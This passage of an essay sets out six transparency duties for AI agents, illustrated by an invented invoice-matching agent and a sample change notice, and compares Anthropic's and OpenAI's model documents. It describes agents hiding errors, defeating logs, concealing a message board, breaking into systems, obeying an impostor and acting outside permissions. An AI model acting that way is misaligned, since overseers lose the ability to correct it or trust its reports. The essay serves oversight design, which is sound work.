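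Anthropic also says Claude shouldn't influence the training, values or instructions of any AI model, including itself, in ways its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The last condition matters for an agent that works at night. If the finance manager has never mentioned the matching script, the invoice agent can't treat that silence as permission. It has to consider what the manager would say, and if it doesn't know, the sensible course is to ask. When Claude writes instructions or memories for itself or other agents, Anthropic wants them to be clear and any approvals in them to be easy to verify.

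OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules rank above those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's rank above the user's. By default, the model shouldn't mislead people by making false statements or by leaving out something that would materially change their understanding. It should volunteer its mistakes and any actions that people might find surprising. Explicit instructions can relax some of these defaults.

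The Model Spec deals with self-modification less directly. It forbids the model to make preserving itself, avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources a goal of its own. It also requires an agent to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and to control and communicate its side effects. For the invoice agent, the question would be whether the scope agreed to by the wholesaler included editing the script. An operator using an OpenAI model should therefore write down whether the agent may change its own files.

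The two documents also differ on hidden reasoning. Anthropic wants Claude's reasoning to reflect what drives its behaviour. OpenAI classes a model's hidden chain of thought and OpenAI's own unpublished policies as privileged information, which the model may decline to reveal but may not lie about. If a wholesaler rented an OpenAI model and asked its agent for the complete reasoning behind an edit, it might be asking for something OpenAI had told the model to withhold.

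Both documents describe what a developer is aiming for and are not evidence of what a model does. OpenAI had published several editions of the Model Spec before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A constitution can also contain conflicting provisions. The Automaton's constitution grants the agent's creator full audit rights but also instructs the agent to guard its reasoning.

### Six duties

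An operator who wants to build such duties into an agent's instructions, or test a model for them, needs a shorter list. These six are defensible, and each is specific enough for a supervisor to notice a violation:

1. Announce a lasting change before making it.
2. Leave the recording intact.
3. Report errors and out-of-scope actions without waiting for a question.
4. State how uncertain it is about its own reasons.
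5. Disclose subagents and successors.
6. Answer a supervisor's questions truthfully.

The case for announcing changes before making them is that a rollback doesn't undo everything a change has caused. Advance notice causes little disruption by comparison, since the old version can keep working while the manager decides.

An agent may make too many lasting changes for anyone to read a notice about each one, so the operator can sort them by what they affect. A note that a customer pays on Fridays can go into a daily list, while an edit to the matching script or to the instructions has to wait for approval. The agent shouldn't do the sorting, because an agent that misjudged a change would probably misjudge its importance as well. If the script fails overnight, the agent can return to the last approved version without asking anyone.

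### Intact logs and personal data

The second duty covers more than deleting entries. An agent can also defeat a log by switching off the recorder, taking a route the recorder doesn't cover, or burying one entry under thousands of others. Under the third demand in *Corrigibility*, an agent that finds the recorder broken should report it. Until someone repairs it, the invoice agent should leave payments to the clerk. Access controls protect a log better than an instruction does, but an agent may find a gap in them before its operator does.

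Complete logs conflict with the protection of personal data. The invoice agent's log contains names, bank details and payment habits, and a customer may have a right to get some of this deleted. The AI Act doesn't override that right, because data protection law takes precedence over the Act's retention periods. The European Union's amendments repeat that the Act doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation, apart from specific exceptions. But datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep data, so an operator can't delete everything immediately.

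The wholesaler can reconcile the two by keeping personal details out of the permanent log. The log would store only a hash of the details, and a separate database would store the details themselves until their deletion date. A plain hash isn't enough, because someone could guess the original. There are only a million possible payments between one cent and €10,000, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within seconds and see which one matches. The recorder should therefore add a long random number to each item before hashing it:

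*h = H(details, random number)*.

Once the wholesaler deletes both the details and the random number, nobody can in practice recover the details from *h*, and the rest of the hash chain remains valid. The agent shouldn't carry out deletion requests on its own log, even genuine ones, because an agent with that power could use a customer's request as a pretext. A person or a separate program should make the deletion and record it.

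### Reports that nobody asked for

The main argument for the third duty is that supervisors can ask only about things they suspect. OpenAI's agents used a message board for weeks before anyone in charge of incident response knew about it, though the agents knew from the start. Anthropic includes a version of this duty in its constitution, which asks Claude to report rogue behaviour by itself or other AIs to its principals even if they haven't asked.

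An operator can easily train an agent out of this habit. Suppose weekend training takes away *R* points for an error that the agent reports and *H* points for a hidden error that the manager discovers, and the manager discovers a share *q* of hidden errors. Reporting then costs the agent less than hiding only if

*R < qH*.

With *R* = 1, *H* = 3 and *q* = 0.2, an agent loses 0.6 points on average by hiding an error and 1 point by reporting it, so training would favour silence. If the morning comparison with the ledger raised *q* to 0.5, the average loss from hiding would rise to 1.5 points, and training would favour reporting. The wholesaler could also lower *R*, but at zero the agent would lose nothing by making errors as long as it reported them. Candour therefore depends partly on independent records, because an agent gains less from hiding errors that are likely to be found.

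Reports should go to the agent's own supervisors. An agent that emailed the police or a newspaper whenever it suspected wrongdoing would do serious damage when it was mistaken, and anyone could trick it with forged evidence. In its constitution, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle but asks Claude to rule it out for now, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement. Under this restriction, a dishonest operator hears about its own misconduct first, so regulators and outside auditors need their own access. In the EU, deployers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities once Article 26 applies.

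### Reasons that an agent cannot know

An agent cannot always disclose why it made a decision. Models often leave out real influences when they explain their decisions, and the invoice agent may be unable to determine whether the instruction about the clerk's queue affected its choice of 2 percent. A rule requiring it to give the true reason for every decision would be impossible to obey, and would probably teach it to invent explanations and state them confidently.

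The fourth duty is therefore only to separate what the record shows, what the agent infers about itself, and what nobody has tested. The agent can truthfully say that the bank statements show transfer fees, that it believes it acted because of them, and that its instructions also rewarded a short queue. A general warning that an AI may be mistaken about its reasons isn't enough, because it would be the same for every decision and the manager would soon stop reading it. If the agent names the queue instruction, the manager can rerun the decision without it.

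The manager should also not count the agent's explanation toward its training score. Otherwise, the agent will learn to sound confident or suitably humble regardless of the facts.

### Subagents and successors

A subagent or successor can take over an agent's work without inheriting its obligations. The fifth duty, from the fourth demand in *Corrigibility*, is therefore to tell the supervisor about any new agent before it starts work. The supervisor needs to know which model the new agent runs on, where it runs, what it may do, and which recorder covers it. If the invoice agent trained a small matching model, the supervisor also needs to know what training data it used and which checkpoint generated that data, because one model can pass a trait to another through data that looks harmless.

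The duty must also pass to each new agent, or the chain of notices would end with the first subagent that created another. The harness should also register new agents and refuse credentials to unregistered ones. A subagent that needs the ledger's password then can't do much before someone knows it exists.

Operators who would find a notice for each of thousands of short-lived subagents useless can instead approve a type of subagent, with fixed permissions and a maximum number. They can then ask for a notice only before the agent exceeds those limits.

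### Truthful answers and the people who ask

An agent that must answer truthfully can still decline some questions. If a customer asks the invoice agent how short a payment can be before anyone notices, the agent should decline, because customers who knew about the 2 percent tolerance could take advantage of it. The agent should not give a false answer, such as a claim that the wholesaler accepts only exact amounts, because that would mislead the customer and leave the manager unable to rely on anything else the agent said.

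The same distinction helps when the operator, the user and the developer want different things. The developer may want to keep its model's hidden reasoning private, and the operator may want to keep its pricing rules from users. Each can tell the agent to withhold something, provided the agent admits it is withholding it, but none should be able to make the agent lie to the others. If a wholesaler told its agent to deny to the outside accountants that any tolerance existed, the wholesaler would be using the agent to commit fraud, and the agent should refuse.

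Companies also have good reasons to keep records from outsiders. A full log may reveal a vendor's prompts, and someone who knew which words triggered an audit could avoid them. These reasons justify controlling who reads the log, but not keeping an incomplete one. A reviewer can inspect confidential material on the company's premises, or receive the entries on self-modification without the customers' details. Similarly, the new EU rules let companies under investigation by the AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems, see the office's file on terms that protect other parties' business secrets. The office sets the terms if the parties can't agree.

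Supervisors can misuse the logs they read. The invoice agent's log includes the clerk's corrections, so the finance manager could use it to time the clerk's work without telling the clerk. The wholesaler should record who reads the log and why, and should tell the clerk what it contains. For high-risk systems in the workplace, the European Commission's text of Article 26 will require employers to inform affected workers before using them.

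Someone who claims to be a supervisor may also be an impostor. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash did considerable damage to its own email setup at the request of a researcher who wasn't its owner. The agent's duty is to answer people the operator has authorised, so the harness should check who is asking before the agent discloses anything. The wholesaler could require two people for approvals with large consequences. Similarly, the AI Act will in most cases require two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

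If an agent has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or taken over its chain of supervision, it no longer has a legitimate supervisor to report to. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should then stop helping and become passive, without deception, sabotage or escape. A thief might therefore still be able to retrain the model. But an agent that fought back whenever it judged its supervisors illegitimate would also fight legitimate ones when it judged wrongly, and an attacker could cause that mistake with a forged message.

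### A change notice from the invoice agent

The invented notice below shows how the duties could apply to the 2 percent tolerance. The agent proposes the change on October 4 and keeps using version 41 while it waits. The last column gives the source of each entry, because many can come from the harness and so don't depend on the agent's honesty.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Replace version 41 of the matching script with version 42 (hash and full diff attached) | Harness |
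| Effect | Closes an invoice if the payment is at least 98 percent of the amount due. There is no upper limit, so a payment of €10,000 would close an invoice for €1,000. | Agent |
| Test on September's 1,200 payments | Version 41 closed 1,020 invoices and version 42 closed 1,098. Of the 78 additional invoices, the clerk had accepted 71 as paid and pursued the shortfall on 7. | Harness |
| Not tested | Overpayments, because there were none in September | Agent |
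| Stated reason | Foreign banks deduct transfer fees. Bank statements show a fee for 64 of the 78 payments and none for the other 14, which include the 7 that the clerk pursued. | Agent, with statements attached |
| Other possible influences | My instructions reward a short queue for the clerk. I don't know whether this affected the proposal. Running me without that instruction would test it. | Agent |
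| Permissions and other agents | No new permissions, subagents or successors | Harness |
| Related changes | One new line in my notes: "foreign payments often arrive short because of fees" | Harness |
| Errors to report | On October 2, I marked one invoice as paid by hand, which is outside my permissions. The clerk has the details. | Agent |
| Reversal | The harness can restore version 41 and remove the note. The clerk would have to reopen any invoices closed in error. | Agent |
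| Decision needed from | Finance manager. Version 41 stays in use until then. | Harness |

With this notice, the manager can request changes instead of only approving or refusing. All seven payments that the clerk pursued were among the 14 without a visible fee, so the manager could ask for a version that accepts a short payment only when the bank statement shows a fee and still sends overpayments to the clerk. Based on September's figures, that version would close 64 additional invoices, none of which the clerk had disputed.

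The agent could still have lied in the entries it wrote. If it had left out the missing upper limit, a careful reader would have caught the omission in the attached diff. The morning comparison with the ledger would have shown the invoice it closed by hand on October 2. Its answer about the queue is the hardest to verify, and the manager would need the reruns to do it.
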